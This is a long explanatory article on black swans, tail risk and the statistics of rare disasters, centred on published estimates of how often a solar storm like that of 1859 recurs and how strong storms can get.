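# Black swan events and tail risk in technology dependence: why rare catastrophic shocks are hard to plan for

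## What a black swan is, and why short records mislead

A black swan is an event that the people it hits did not expect, that has an extreme effect, and that looks predictable only in hindsight. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and former options trader, gave the phrase this meaning, most fully in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Tail risk, a related idea from statistics, is the risk of rare, extreme outcomes at the far end of a probability distribution.

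Both ideas apply to modern societies' dependence on technology. Hospitals, banks and factories all depend on the same power grids, navigation satellites, widely used software and handful of encryption methods. These work almost all the time, but a severe failure in any of them could do far more damage than an ordinary breakdown. Such failures are so rare that planners have few past cases to study, and for some kinds they have none.

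The phrase is much older than Taleb. Europeans long used "black swan" to mean something that does not exist, because every swan they knew of was white. Then, in 1697, Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia. That single sighting disproved the old belief, which no number of white swans could have proved.

### Taleb's definition

Taleb sets three conditions for a black swan, and Krausmann and Necci (2021) point out in *Thinking the unthinkable* that an event must meet all of them. The event must be an outlier, so far from normal expectations that nothing in past experience pointed convincingly to it. Its impact must be extreme. And people must afterwards explain it in ways that make it seem foreseeable.

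Whether an event meets the first condition depends on the observer. Taleb's standard example is a turkey that a butcher feeds every day. Each meal adds to its evidence that humans are kind, so that evidence is strongest on the day before the slaughter. The slaughter is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher, who expects it. In his technical book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. He thinks an objective probability model of black swans, one that holds for every observer, is impossible and would defeat the purpose of the idea.

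Some economists find that too loose for policy. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, sort large shocks by how much people knew beforehand. White swans are "known knowns", rare events whose odds experts can estimate. Grey swans are "known unknowns", events that people know can happen but cannot put reliable odds on. Black swans are "unknown unknowns", events outside human experience until the first one happens. On this account, once a black swan has happened, later events of its kind are grey swans, because people know they are possible. Barth and Schreft also argue that a 100-year storm cannot be a black swan, because placing an event in the tail of a distribution requires already having a distribution that is roughly right.

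Most of the shocks that worry grid operators and security agencies are grey swans, meaning they are rare and extreme but known to be possible and open to rough modelling. Severe solar storms are one example. Observers recorded one in September 1859, now known as the Carrington event, and physicists understand the mechanism, so the open questions are how often such storms occur and how large they can be. Large cyberattacks are also grey swans as a class. Since the NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017, nobody who runs a large network can call such an attack inconceivable. The route the next attack takes may still be a black swan for the firms it hits, though presumably not for the attackers. Taleb notes that a grey swan for an analyst who uses a heavy-tailed model will be a black swan for one who relies on thin-tailed models.

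### The dispute over the label

The term has critics among people who investigate accidents. Their complaint is that it works as an excuse. If nobody could have seen a disaster coming, nobody is to blame for it. Krausmann and Necci, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, study industrial accidents that natural hazards set off, and they write that not one of those they have encountered would qualify as a black swan. They draw on three senses of the term that the risk researchers Aven and Krohn distinguished:

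- events that science knows nothing about;
- events that are unknown to the person or company concerned, though known to others;
- events that people know about but dismiss as too unlikely to matter.

Krausmann and Necci accept only the first. They see the second as a failure to learn and the third as a decision to accept a risk.

In one of their cases, the river Elbe flooded a Czech chemical plant in August 2002, causing the release of more than 80 tonnes of chlorine. The plant had protection against a 100-year flood, but the water rose 1.3 metres above that level. One account described the flood's speed as unlike that of any in the past century, but older records showed similar floods in the area. Krausmann and Necci also cite Baybutt's review of 68 chemical industry incidents, which found that all of them were predictable and preventable.

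In that kind of review, investigators already know the outcome and will nearly always find warning signs. Taleb warns against this in his third condition. The Czech case is stronger evidence than the 68 incidents taken together, because the flood records existed before the plant flooded and anyone could have consulted them.

Taleb objected when commentators called the coronavirus pandemic a black swan, saying that he and others had predicted it, which made it a white one. He told Bernard Avishai, in *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* (2020), that he had not meant to supply "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". The economist John Kay notes in *Coronavirus* (2020) that before the First Fleet sailed for Australia, nobody would have offered long odds against black swans, because nobody had thought of the bet. Writers still disagree about which events qualify. Barth and Schreft found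 the pandemic labelled black, grey and white, and they themselves count it as black.

Taleb and the critics both object when people apply the term to something that others had foreseen, but they disagree about whose knowledge counts. For Taleb, the label depends on what the victims expected. Krausmann and Necci worry that a company could then call an event a black swan because it had not read its own archives.

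### Return periods

Grey swans at least invite numbers, and the usual one is the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year event has about a 1% chance of happening in each year. Over n years the chance of at least one event with return period T is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

which gives a 100-year event a 9.6% chance in 10 years and a 26% chance in 30. The second figure appears in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a guide from the US Geological Survey, as the risk to a house on the 100-year floodplain over the life of a 30-year mortgage.

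| Return period | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 30 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 100 years | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 500 years | 2% | 6% | 18% |

Floods of the 10-year size need not come at even intervals. In 98 years of measurements on the Embarras River in Illinois, they came anywhere from 4 to 28 years apart.

The figure is also an estimate, and often an imprecise one. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range for the 100-year flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. Hydrologists can calculate the estimate with as little as ten years of data, according to USGS's *100 year flood*, and they revise it when a very large flood arrives. The estimate therefore tends to jump just after the flood it should have helped planners prepare for.

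All of this assumes that the process producing the events stays the same. Kay thinks this is more likely for natural phenomena than for social ones, because the structure of the physical world changes less than business, finance and politics do. A single technological disaster can involve both. The Sun may behave today much as it did in 1859, but the world then had telegraph lines and no power grid, so the damage from that year's solar storm is a poor guide to the damage a similar storm would do now.

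### Years without an event

Often the record contains no event of the feared size. Statisticians then use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from zero to about 3/n.

Suppose a grid has run for 60 years without a collapse of some given size. If the yearly chance of such a collapse is p, the chance of no collapse in 60 years is (1 − p)^60. Setting that equal to 5% gives a p of just under 5%, or about 3/60, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 60-year record therefore cannot rule out a collapse that happens about every 20 years on average, though it does not show that the rate is that high. A 100-year event has about a 55% chance of not occurring in 60 years, so the record does little to separate a 100-year risk from a 1,000-year one.

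A single event on record still leaves the average gap between events very uncertain. One event in 60 years is compatible, at the same level of confidence, with an average gap of about 11 to about 2,400 years.

### Thin tails and heavy tails

The size of losses matters as much as their frequency, and it depends on the shape of the loss distribution.

Human height has a thin tail. Suppose two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unusual. By far the most likely explanation is that both are about 2.05 metres tall. Wealth has a heavy tail. If two random people own $36 million between them, the most likely split is close to $35,999,000 and $1,000. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* uses these examples to show why insurance works for some risks and not for others. A single event can ruin an insurer when tails are heavy, but when they are thin, ruin takes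 a long run of bad luck that the insurer can see building up.

The most common heavy-tailed model is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls as a fixed power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent. Events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer when a is 2, but only about sixteen times rarer when a is 1.2. In the simplest version, the Pareto distribution, the power law holds from some smallest loss L upwards, and the average loss is L × a/(a − 1). This is 3L for an exponent of 1.5, 6L for 1.2 and 11L for 1.1. When the exponent is 1, the mean is infinite. In practice, the average of the record never settles, because it keeps jumping upwards as larger events arrive.

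Real losses cannot be infinite, because there is only so much to destroy. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) uses this fact to estimate a finite average loss. The method sets an upper limit on the loss, rescales the data so that the limit moves to infinity, fits a tail to the rescaled data, and converts back to the original scale. The resulting average is called the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data. It depends on the chosen limit, which is hard to determine for a shock to a whole economy.

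Averages of heavy-tailed data become reliable slowly, even when the distribution has a finite mean. Taleb calculates that it takes about a hundred billion observations to estimate the mean of an "80/20" Pareto distribution (the kind in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land) as precisely as 30 observations estimate the mean of a normal distribution. In that Pareto distribution, 92% of observations fall below the true mean.

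### Estimating the tail

Engineers sometimes design levees for the worst flood on record. Taleb points out that this method is flawed because that flood was itself worse than any before it. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, tries to do better by using only the largest observations to estimate events at or beyond the edge of the record.

In one standard version the analyst picks a high threshold u, discards everything below it, and studies the excesses, the amounts y by which the remaining events overshot. For a very wide class of distributions, and as long as the events are independent and come from the same process, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

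P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail with exponent a = 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, exp(−y/σ), which has a thin tail. A negative ξ means a hard upper limit at u + σ/|ξ|. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), which exists only when ξ is below 1. This is the same as the earlier condition that the tail exponent must be above 1.

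The estimate then depends heavily on ξ. Suppose a company has suffered 20 losses above $1 million in 40 years, and σ is $1 million. The formula gives a loss above $10 million about once in 60 years if ξ is 0.5, once in 340 years if ξ is 0.2, and once in 16,000 years if ξ is zero. Twenty losses are usually too few to show which value is right. Raising the threshold leaves even fewer data points, and lowering it lets ordinary events distort the fit.

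### How much of the average loss the record misses

We can combine these pieces to calculate how much of the average loss per event comes from the largest 2% of events, which matters to anyone setting a budget or an insurance premium.

Suppose two kinds of loss both average $6 million per event. The first follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. One event in fifty exceeds $23 million, and those events average $29 million. The second follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.2 and a minimum loss of $1 million. One event in fifty exceeds $26 million, a similar threshold, but those events average $156 million. Because they make up 2% of events, they contribute just over $3 million of the $6 million average, or 52%. In the exponential case, the largest 2% of losses contribute 10%.

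For a Pareto tail with exponent a, the largest fraction q of events accounts for a share q^((a−1)/a) of the total (Taleb and Douady, 2014, *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*). Setting q to 0.02 gives the middle column below.

| Losses | Share of average loss from events rarer than 1 in 50 | Expected share from events larger than any in a record of 50 |
|---|---|---|
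| Exponential | 10% | 9% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 14% | 12% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 27% | 24% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.2 | 52% | 48% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 70% | 67% |

The right-hand column comes from a slightly different question, examined in *What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020), about how much of the true average comes from events larger than any in a sample of n. The chance that the next event will break the record is 1/(n + 1) whatever the distribution, so about 2% after fifty events. Heavy tails don't change that chance, but they make the record-breaking events larger. With an exponent of 1.2, about half of the expected loss typically comes from events larger than any in a sample of fifty.

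Most such records give too low an average, but a few contain an extreme event and give one that is far too high. The errors cancel over many samples, but a planner has only one, and its average will probably be too low. In Taleb's simulations with an exponent of 1.25, the average of a thousand observations fell below the true mean about 80% of the time. Direct measures of concentration also tend to come out too low. Taleb and Douady found that with an exponent of 1.1, the top 1% of events account for 66% of the total, but their measured share averages 41% in samples of a thousand and is still only 61% in samples of a hundred million.

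Taleb's remedy is to estimate the exponent first and compute the mean from it, since the exponent is much easier to estimate accurately than the mean. This is sound advice, but fifty events still leave the exponent uncertain. Its standard error is roughly a/√n, where a is the exponent and n is the number of events, so fifty events from a tail with exponent 1.5 give a 95% range of about 1.1 to 1.9. The largest 2% of events account for 70% of the average loss if the exponent is 1.1, and 16% if it is 1.9. This uncertainty also raises the sensible estimate of that share, because, as Taleb and Douady show, the share rises faster as the exponent falls than it drops as the exponent rises. The midpoint of 70% and 16% is 43%, well above the 27% implied by an exponent of 1.5.

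Nobody knows whether a given technological loss follows a power law even at the largest sizes, and some losses may have a fairly low upper limit. The calculation shows that a planner often cannot determine which case applies from fifty events, however carefully recorded.

### Silent evidence

Records are seldom complete. Taleb calls the failures that leave no trace in them "silent evidence" and illustrates the idea with a story from Cicero. Someone showed Diagoras, a Greek known for not believing in the gods, painted tablets of worshippers who had prayed and then survived a shipwreck. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had prayed and drowned.

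Technological records have similar gaps. A company that pays an extortionist may never tell anyone, and a firm that fails may not survive to report the cause. Near misses are another important gap because they are the closest thing to data on disasters that have not yet happened. Krausmann and Necci note that industry largely overlooks them.

How much a clean record shows therefore depends on how likely failures were to be recorded. *Missing data as data*, a discussion of how to treat gaps in datasets, argues that it is easier to believe a city has few burglaries when 99% of residents report none than when 10% do. The rule of three also needs adjusting for unrecorded failures. If only one serious failure in three would have entered the record, 60 clean years allow a rate of up to about 15% a year, or one every seven years.

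## How likely is another solar storm like that of 1859?

On 1 September 1859 the English astronomer Richard Carrington was studying a large group of sunspots when he saw patches of brilliant light break out in it. This was the first solar flare on record. About 18 hours later a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field, began. Carrington noted the coincidence but would not claim a connection from a single case, as Cliver, Schrijver and colleagues (2022) recount in *Extreme solar events*.

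Physicists have since established that the Sun had thrown out a coronal mass ejection, a huge cloud of plasma that carries its own magnetic field, and that the cloud struck Earth's magnetic field. People saw auroras from Honolulu, and in Santiago, Chile, they appeared directly overhead. Telegraph stations in several countries reported faults, and some were unusable for hours. According to *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019), there is no evidence that the disruption harmed the wider economy.

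### How strong the storm was

During the 1859 storm, the traces from automatic magnetic recorders at Greenwich and Kew, near London, ran off the scale. But observers at the Colaba Observatory in Bombay took readings by hand about every ten minutes, so a record of the peak survives. In 2003 Tsurutani and colleagues used it to estimate the storm's strength at −1,760 nanotesla (nT).

That figure is given on the Dst index, the usual measure of storm strength. Dst measures the average hourly drop in the horizontal part of Earth's magnetic field at four low-latitude observatories: Hermanus in South Africa, Kakioka in Japan, Honolulu and San Juan. On quiet days it stays between −20 and +20 nT. A value below −50 nT counts as a storm and one below −250 nT as a superstorm. The index begins in 1957, and its lowest value so far is −589 nT, on 14 March 1989, during the storm that blacked out Québec.

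The Bombay figure is the lowest single reading at one station, not really a Dst value. Siscoe and colleagues averaged the same readings over an hour and got about −850 nT, though one of their estimates is as weak as −625 nT. A later analysis of the Bombay record, which Cliver and colleagues report, gives −949 ± 30 nT. Aurora sightings in South America suggest a stronger storm, of about −1,200 nT, because auroras appear overhead closer to the equator as storms get stronger. However, the formula behind that estimate comes from storms no stronger than about −350 nT. Researchers also disagree about whether the sharp dip at Bombay came from the ring current, the belt of charged particles around Earth that Dst tracks, or from electric currents linked to the aurora.

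Most studies of frequency therefore define a storm like that of 1859 as one beyond −850 nT, and a few use −1,760 nT.

Dst is also only a rough guide to a storm's effects on the ground. Storms affect power grids through geomagnetically induced currents, which flow through long conductors when the magnetic field changes quickly. On a Finnish gas pipeline, the largest such current of that solar cycle, 57 amperes, came on 29 October 2003, when Dst had barely reached the level of an intense storm. Three weeks later, Dst fell to −422 nT, but the current peaked at only 24 amperes. Viljanen et al. (2026) modelled the electric fields that a storm of the 1859 class could produce in northern Europe, and their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 20.4 times those of the October 2003 storm.

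### Estimates from the modern record

The best-known estimate, from *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Riley, 2012), is a chance of about 12% that a storm beyond −850 nT would occur in the following decade. A *Wired* headline presented this as a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe by 2020. Riley fitted a power law to past storms and assumed that it continues beyond the largest of them. The same method gave 1.5% for −1,760 nT. The two figures imply a tail exponent of about 2.9, so a storm twice as strong is seven or eight times rarer.

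Parrott (2015), in *A second look*, found several problems in Riley's calculations. Riley had also applied his method to the speeds of coronal mass ejections. Using all ejections faster than 700 kilometres per second, he got an 85% chance per decade, which he rejected as not credible. He then used only the few dozen faster than 2,000 kilometres per second and got 12%. When Parrott tried to reproduce Riley's Dst estimate, he got 16% or 27%, depending on how he read Riley's description.

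In 2015, David Roodman, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested the power law on 373 storms beyond −100 nT from 1957 to 2014, counting readings within 48 hours of each other as one storm. A power law fitted in Riley's way gave a 17.6% chance per decade of a storm beyond −850 nT. Roodman then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard tool of extreme value theory, to the storms beyond −150 nT and got 0.33%. He preferred the lower number because storms beyond about −300 nT are rarer than the power law implies. But he admitted that it looked a little low, since it implies only about a 6.6% chance of any such storm in the 20 decades since the industrial revolution, a period that includes the 1859 storm.

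Roodman's 95% range for that estimate ran from 0 to 4%, but he came to doubt it because the usual formulas for such ranges assume large samples, and large storms are rare. He generated millions of artificial datasets with known tails and counted how often each method's range contained the true value for the 100-year storm. Most of the "95%" ranges contained it only 85–90% of the time. The likelihood ratio test, a method from 1938, came close to 95%. Using that test and a correction for small-sample bias, Open Philanthropy's *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic “Big One”* raised the central estimate to 0.70% per decade and widened the range to 0–11.6%. The upper end is close to the 12% estimate that Roodman had set out to criticise.

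A lognormal curve gives results between these. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so the tail eventually thins faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2015) fitted a lognormal curve to the storms of 1957–2012 and found that it described them better than a power law did. Fitting the curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed data most probable, gave 1.13 storms beyond −850 nT per century (95% range 0.42 to 2.41), or one every 88 years on average. Fitting it by weighted least squares instead gave one every 278 years.

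Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, estimated the chance of such a storm per decade at 10.3% with a power law and 3.0% with a lognormal distribution, and the ranges overlap heavily. They also warned that the Sun seemed to be entering a quieter period, in which case both figures might be upper limits.

Moriña and colleagues modelled the gaps between storms instead of their sizes. The usual assumption is that storms arrive independently at a constant rate, which makes the gaps follow an exponential distribution. The Dst record from 1957 to 2017 has too many short gaps and too many long ones for that. They used a Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a gap lasts longer than t is

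S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^γ)

The fitted γ is 0.68. A value below 1 means that storms cluster, so the chance of another falls as time passes without one. The time scale τ grows exponentially with storm size, doubling for every additional 57 nT. It is about 7 years for a storm of −400 nT and 1,544 years for one of −850 nT, though the fitted data go only as far as −400 nT. This gives a 0.92% chance of a −850 nT storm in the decade 2018–2027, with a range of 0.46% to 1.87%. For a −1,760 nT storm, the chance is 0.0005%.

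That calculation assumes that no storm beyond −850 nT had occurred since 1859, but two may have. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) puts the storm of February 1872 at −834 nT or beyond, and the storm of May 1921 at about −907 ± 132 nT. Counting from 1921 instead barely changes the answer, which becomes about 1%. The harder problem is that those storms were unlikely under the model. It gives about a 4% chance that a second such storm would follow the first within 12 years, as in 1872, and about a 9% chance that a third would come within the next 49.

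### Estimates from longer records

*The Extreme Space Weather Event in February/March 1941* (2020) explains that storms before 1957 are hard to measure because observatories were few and large storms often drove their instruments off the scale. In the 1941 storm, instruments went off the scale at three of the four stations that the researchers needed for a Dst value. Even so, large storms seem to have been more common in those earlier decades. In the list that Cliver and colleagues compiled, seven storms from 1859 to 1956 reached −500 nT, two of them within a week in 1859, and only one has done so in the 70 years since. The count starts in 1859 because of that year's two storms. Without them, the split is five to one, and chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in five.

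Jeffrey Love, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, found that including older storms raises the estimated risk of an extreme one. Using the Dst record alone, Love (2019), in *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities*, estimated that a 100-year storm would reach only 542 to 553 nT, weaker than the 1989 Québec storm. He then estimated the intensities of the two largest storms in every solar cycle back to 1902. With these, Love (2021), in *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities*, estimated a 100-year storm at 663 nT and the chance of a storm stronger than the 1989 one at 24.6% per solar cycle. Researchers once considered the 1989 storm a 100-year event, but "it's more like 45 years," Love told Space Weather Archive in *The Chance of Storms Just Doubled* (2021).

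Chapman, Horne and Watkins, in *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles* (2020), used a different index that goes back to 1868. The aa index combines readings from two observatories on opposite sides of the globe, but it records activity in coarse steps, so it measures the peaks of large storms badly. They therefore averaged the highest 0.5% of each year's readings. This average tracks the year's lowest Dst value fairly well in the decades when both indices exist, and it gave them 150 yearly estimates of that value. An exponential curve fits the 100 largest closely, and extending it by one more rank gives a 1-in-151-year storm of −809 nT, with a range of −663 to −955. A storm of −850 nT falls within that range, so they put its chance at 0.7% a year, or 6.8% per decade. A storm of −1,760 nT lies so far off the curve that they think it would need special conditions, in which case its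 likelihood could not be estimated from the frequency of ordinary superstorms.

The substitute for Dst also has a gap. The ten most active years on the list include 1921, 1938 and 2003 but not 1872, when a storm may have been stronger than the one in 1859.

*Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) estimates how often storms near −1,760 nT occur. It uses storms from 1976 to 2000 to calculate how often magnetic clouds, the type of solar eruption most likely to cause large storms, produced storms beyond −50, −70, −100, −150 and −200 nT. The paper fits three curves to these rates to estimate the frequency of storms beyond −1,700 nT. A power law fitted to the last three points gives one every 142 years, a power law with its exponent fixed at 2.5 gives one every 447 years, and a curve that bends downwards gives one every 12,200 years. The paper adopts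 the middle estimate, reported as about 500 years and accurate to within a factor of three. Love used no curve in a 2012 study listed by Cliver and colleagues. He treated 1859 as a single event in the years up to 2011 and got an average gap of 159 years.

Researchers can also estimate the odds from solar flares, whose X-rays satellites have measured since the 1970s. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares* (Elvidge and Angling, 2016) estimates that a flare as large as Carrington's occurs about once in 100 years, with a 95% range of 30 to 900 years. *Extreme Value Analysis of Solar Flare Events* (Tsiftsi and De la Luz, 2018) estimates once in 110 years. A severe storm also requires a cloud of plasma to hit Earth with the cloud's magnetic field pointing southward, so storms like Carrington's should be rarer than flares of that size.

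Recent work has added storms to the record without changing these estimates much. The 2025 review *New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality* still quotes the result from Moriña and colleagues. The storm of May 2024 reached −412 nT (*36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints*, 2026). *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* (Elvidge and Themens, 2024) rates it a 1-in-12.5-year event by size and a 1-in-41-year event by duration.

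### The estimates side by side

The table gives every estimate as a chance per decade, converted with the return-period formula where a study reports an average gap between storms. Ranges are 95% ranges unless marked otherwise. Kataoka's result is taken from the summary in *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts*.

| Estimate | Record | Curve or method | Chance per decade | Range |
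|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Storm beyond −850 nT** | | | | |
| Riley (2012) | Dst | Power law | 12% | |
| Roodman (2015) | Dst, 1957–2014 | Power law | 17.6% | 9.4–31.8% |
| Roodman (2015) | Dst, 1957–2014 | Generalized Pareto | 0.33% | 0–4.0% |
| Roodman, revised | Dst since 1957 | Generalized Pareto | 0.70% | 0–11.6% |
| Love and colleagues | Dst, 1957–2012 | Lognormal, maximum likelihood | 11% | 4–22% |
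| Love and colleagues | Dst, 1957–2012 | Lognormal, least squares | 3.5% | |
| Riley and Love | Dst, 1964–2016 | Power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% |
| Riley and Love | Dst, 1957–2016 | Power law | 19% | |
| Riley and Love | Dst | Lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% |
| Kataoka | Storms and sunspot numbers | Power law | 4–6% | |
| Moriña and colleagues | Dst, 1957–2017 | Weibull gaps | 0.92% | 0.46–1.87% |
| Chapman and colleagues | aa, 1868–2017 | Exponential | 6.8% | |
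| **Storm beyond about −1,760 nT** | | | | |
| Riley (2012) | Dst | Power law | 1.5% | |
| Love (2012) | 1859–2011 | Count of one event | 6.1% | |
| Yermolaev and colleagues | Dst, 1976–2000 | Power law, exponent 2.5 | 2.0% | 0.7–6% |
| Moriña and colleagues | Dst, 1957–2017 | Weibull gaps | 0.0005% | 0.0001–0.003% |
| **Storm stronger than that of 1989** | | | | |
| Love (2021) | 1902–2016 | Weibull with a ceiling | 20% | 12–25% (68% range) |
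| **Flare the size of Carrington's** | | | | |
| Elvidge and Angling | X-rays, 1986–2016 | Generalized Pareto | 9.6% | 1–29% |
| Tsiftsi and De la Luz | X-rays, 1975–2017 | Generalized Pareto | 9% | |

### Where the spread comes from

Several pairs of rows differ in only one choice, so they show how much that choice matters.

Moving the threshold from −850 to −1,760 nT divides Riley's power-law estimate by 8 and Moriña and colleagues' thin-tailed estimate by about 1,800. The dispute over how strong the 1859 storm was therefore matters much more with a thin tail, where the storm's strength determines whether a repeat is a remote risk or practically impossible.

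The start date of the record matters less, but seven more years of data nearly double Riley and Love's power-law estimate, from about 10% per decade with data starting in 1964 to about 19% with data starting in 1957. The extra years include the maximum of a very active solar cycle, and Chapman and colleagues list two of them, 1958 and 1960, among the ten most active years since 1868.

The estimated chance of another such storm depends most on which curve is fitted to the data. Replacing the power law with a lognormal cuts Riley and Love's estimate to less than a third. Replacing it with a generalized Pareto cuts Roodman's to about a fiftieth, and the estimates from the three curves that Yermolaev and colleagues drew differ by a factor of 86. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) uses an extreme-value fit to put an upper limit at −851 nT, which would make the chance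 of anything stronger zero. However, Love found in 2019 that there are too few Dst data to estimate such a limit usefully.

### Why a good fit cannot settle the curve

Most of these studies tried to choose the curve that fits the data best, but the curves are nearly identical where there are data. Roodman's full report shows this with a power law and an exponential that look much alike on an ordinary graph, even though the power law makes an event ten times the typical size 1,000 times more likely than the exponential does.

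Real storms also do little to show which of the three curves from Yermolaev and colleagues is right. Over the 25 years of data, the curves imply about 2.0, 1.2 and 0.65 storms beyond −500 nT. One occurred, in March 1989. The chance of exactly one such storm is 27%, 36% and 34% respectively, so it hardly favours any of the curves. They differ strongly only at strengths that no storm in the record reached.

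There are also few large storms to test against. *Web application for retrospective geomagnetic storm detection, main phase analysis* (2026) counts 27 at or below −250 nT between 1964 and May 2026, and many curves can fit so few points.

Published tests disagree about the shape of the tail. Moriña and colleagues reject a power law and accept an exponential. Love's 2021 study found that all three of its models described the data well and that standard tests could not identify the best one. Cliver and colleagues lean towards a power law, mainly because of storms before 1957. They compare two curves that Gopalswamy fitted to the record since that year, an exponential that puts the 1,000-year storm at −845 nT and a power law that puts it at −1,470 nT. The storms of 1859, 1872 and 1921 all appear to have been stronger than −845 nT, and three such storms in about 160 years would be very unlikely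 if the exponential curve were right.

This looks like a better test than another measure of fit, because it checks the curves against large storms they were not fitted to. But the strengths of the three storms are reconstructed from sparse readings. The sample may also be biased, because researchers were searching for great storms of the past and one of the three prompted the search.

### What a planner can use

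Counting past storms gives a rough estimate without fitting a curve. If the storms of 1872 and 1921 both passed −850 nT, there have been two such storms in 167 years, which implies a chance of about 11% per decade. This leaves out the 1859 storm because it is the reason for counting. With only two events, the 95% range runs from about 1% to 35%. The count cannot improve much on the fitted curves, but it is evidence against the lowest of them. If the true chance were 0.7% per decade, the probability of two or more such storms since 1859 would be about 0.6%. If only one of the two storms really passed the threshold, the relevant figure would be the probability of one or more, which is about 11%. The evidence therefore depends heavily on two uncertain reconstructions.

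A reasonable range for the chance of a storm beyond −850 nT is then about 1% to 20% per decade. The upper end is better supported than the middle, because central estimates in the table run from 0.33% to 19%, while the upper ends of the ranges agree more closely: 9% and 19% from Riley and Love, 12% from Roodman's revision, and 22% from Love and colleagues. The main exception is the upper end of 1.87% from Moriña and colleagues, whose range allows for error in the fitted parameters but assumes the form of the model is correct. Tsiftsi and De la Luz warn that such ranges should count as lower bounds on the uncertainty, because they leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong.

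The upper end of the estimates matters most for equipment that takes years to replace. Over 40 years, a 1% chance per decade adds up to about 4%, and a 20% chance per decade to about 59%. Elvidge and Angling, who studied flares, similarly suggested that national risk registers treat a flare like Carrington's as a 1-in-30-year event in the worst case, which is the shortest gap in their range. For a "reasonable" worst case, meaning the most severe version that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for, they suggested 1 in 100 years.

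A planner who needs a single number to compare the cost of protection with the losses it would avoid should average the probabilities, not the return periods. If Roodman's estimate of 0.7% per decade and Riley and Love's 10.3% seem equally credible, the average is 5.5% per decade, equivalent to a return period of 177 years. Averaging the two return periods, about 1,420 and 92 years, gives roughly 760 years, which implies less than a quarter of the risk. The higher estimate contributes most of the correct average, so even a planner who gives it only one chance in four of being right should use about 3% per decade.

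The highest estimates of the chance of a −1,760 nT storm are about 6% per decade, but they are based on a single event that most recent work estimates was weaker than that. Kataoka's estimate for a storm like that of 1859 varies with the number of sunspots at the peak of the solar cycle, so a planner could revise the figure about every 11 years. But Chapman and colleagues caution that damaging storms can occur at any point in the cycle.

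## How strong can a solar storm get?

Most of the curves that researchers fit to past storms have no upper limit. A power law, for example, gives some chance, however small, to a storm ten times as strong as any on record. If researchers could establish a maximum, planners could ignore anything stronger.

How much an upper limit on storm strength would help depends on where it lies. Under Riley's power law for the Dst index, which has a tail exponent of about 2.9, about 4% of the storms beyond −850 nT would pass −2,500 nT. A limit at −2,500 nT would remove that 4% and lower the average strength of storms beyond −850 nT from about 1,300 to about 1,180 nT. A limit near −850 nT would remove all the storms beyond that level. Researchers have proposed limits at both values.

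### Limits from physics

The drop in the magnetic field that Dst measures is proportional to the energy of the charged particles in the ring current. *Time scale of the largest imaginable magnetic storm* (Vasyliūnas, 2013) explains why that energy has a limit. Earth's magnetic field holds the particles in place, so their pressure cannot greatly exceed the field's own pressure. The field can hold at most about 9 × 10^16 joules of particle energy, enough to push Dst to about −2,500 nT. To a first approximation, this limit depends only on Earth's own field, so even a far more violent eruption could not exceed it.

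The calculation assumes that some process can fill the whole region with particles up to the maximum pressure, but Vasyliūnas leaves open whether any can. The solar wind, the stream of plasma that always flows from the Sun, could at least supply the energy in about two to six hours under conditions typical of very large storms. Cliver and colleagues report a similar limit, about −2,000 nT, which Liu and others derived in 2020 from a case in which one cloud of plasma travels inside the compressed wind ahead of another.

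Two near misses suggest that storms well beyond −850 nT are possible. In August 1972 a very fast cloud reached Earth, and Gonzalez and others estimated that it would have caused a storm of about −1,400 nT if its magnetic field had pointed south. In July 2012 a cloud left the far side of the Sun and struck a spacecraft instead of Earth. In a model, a hit on Earth at the worst season and time of day produced a storm of −1,182 nT.

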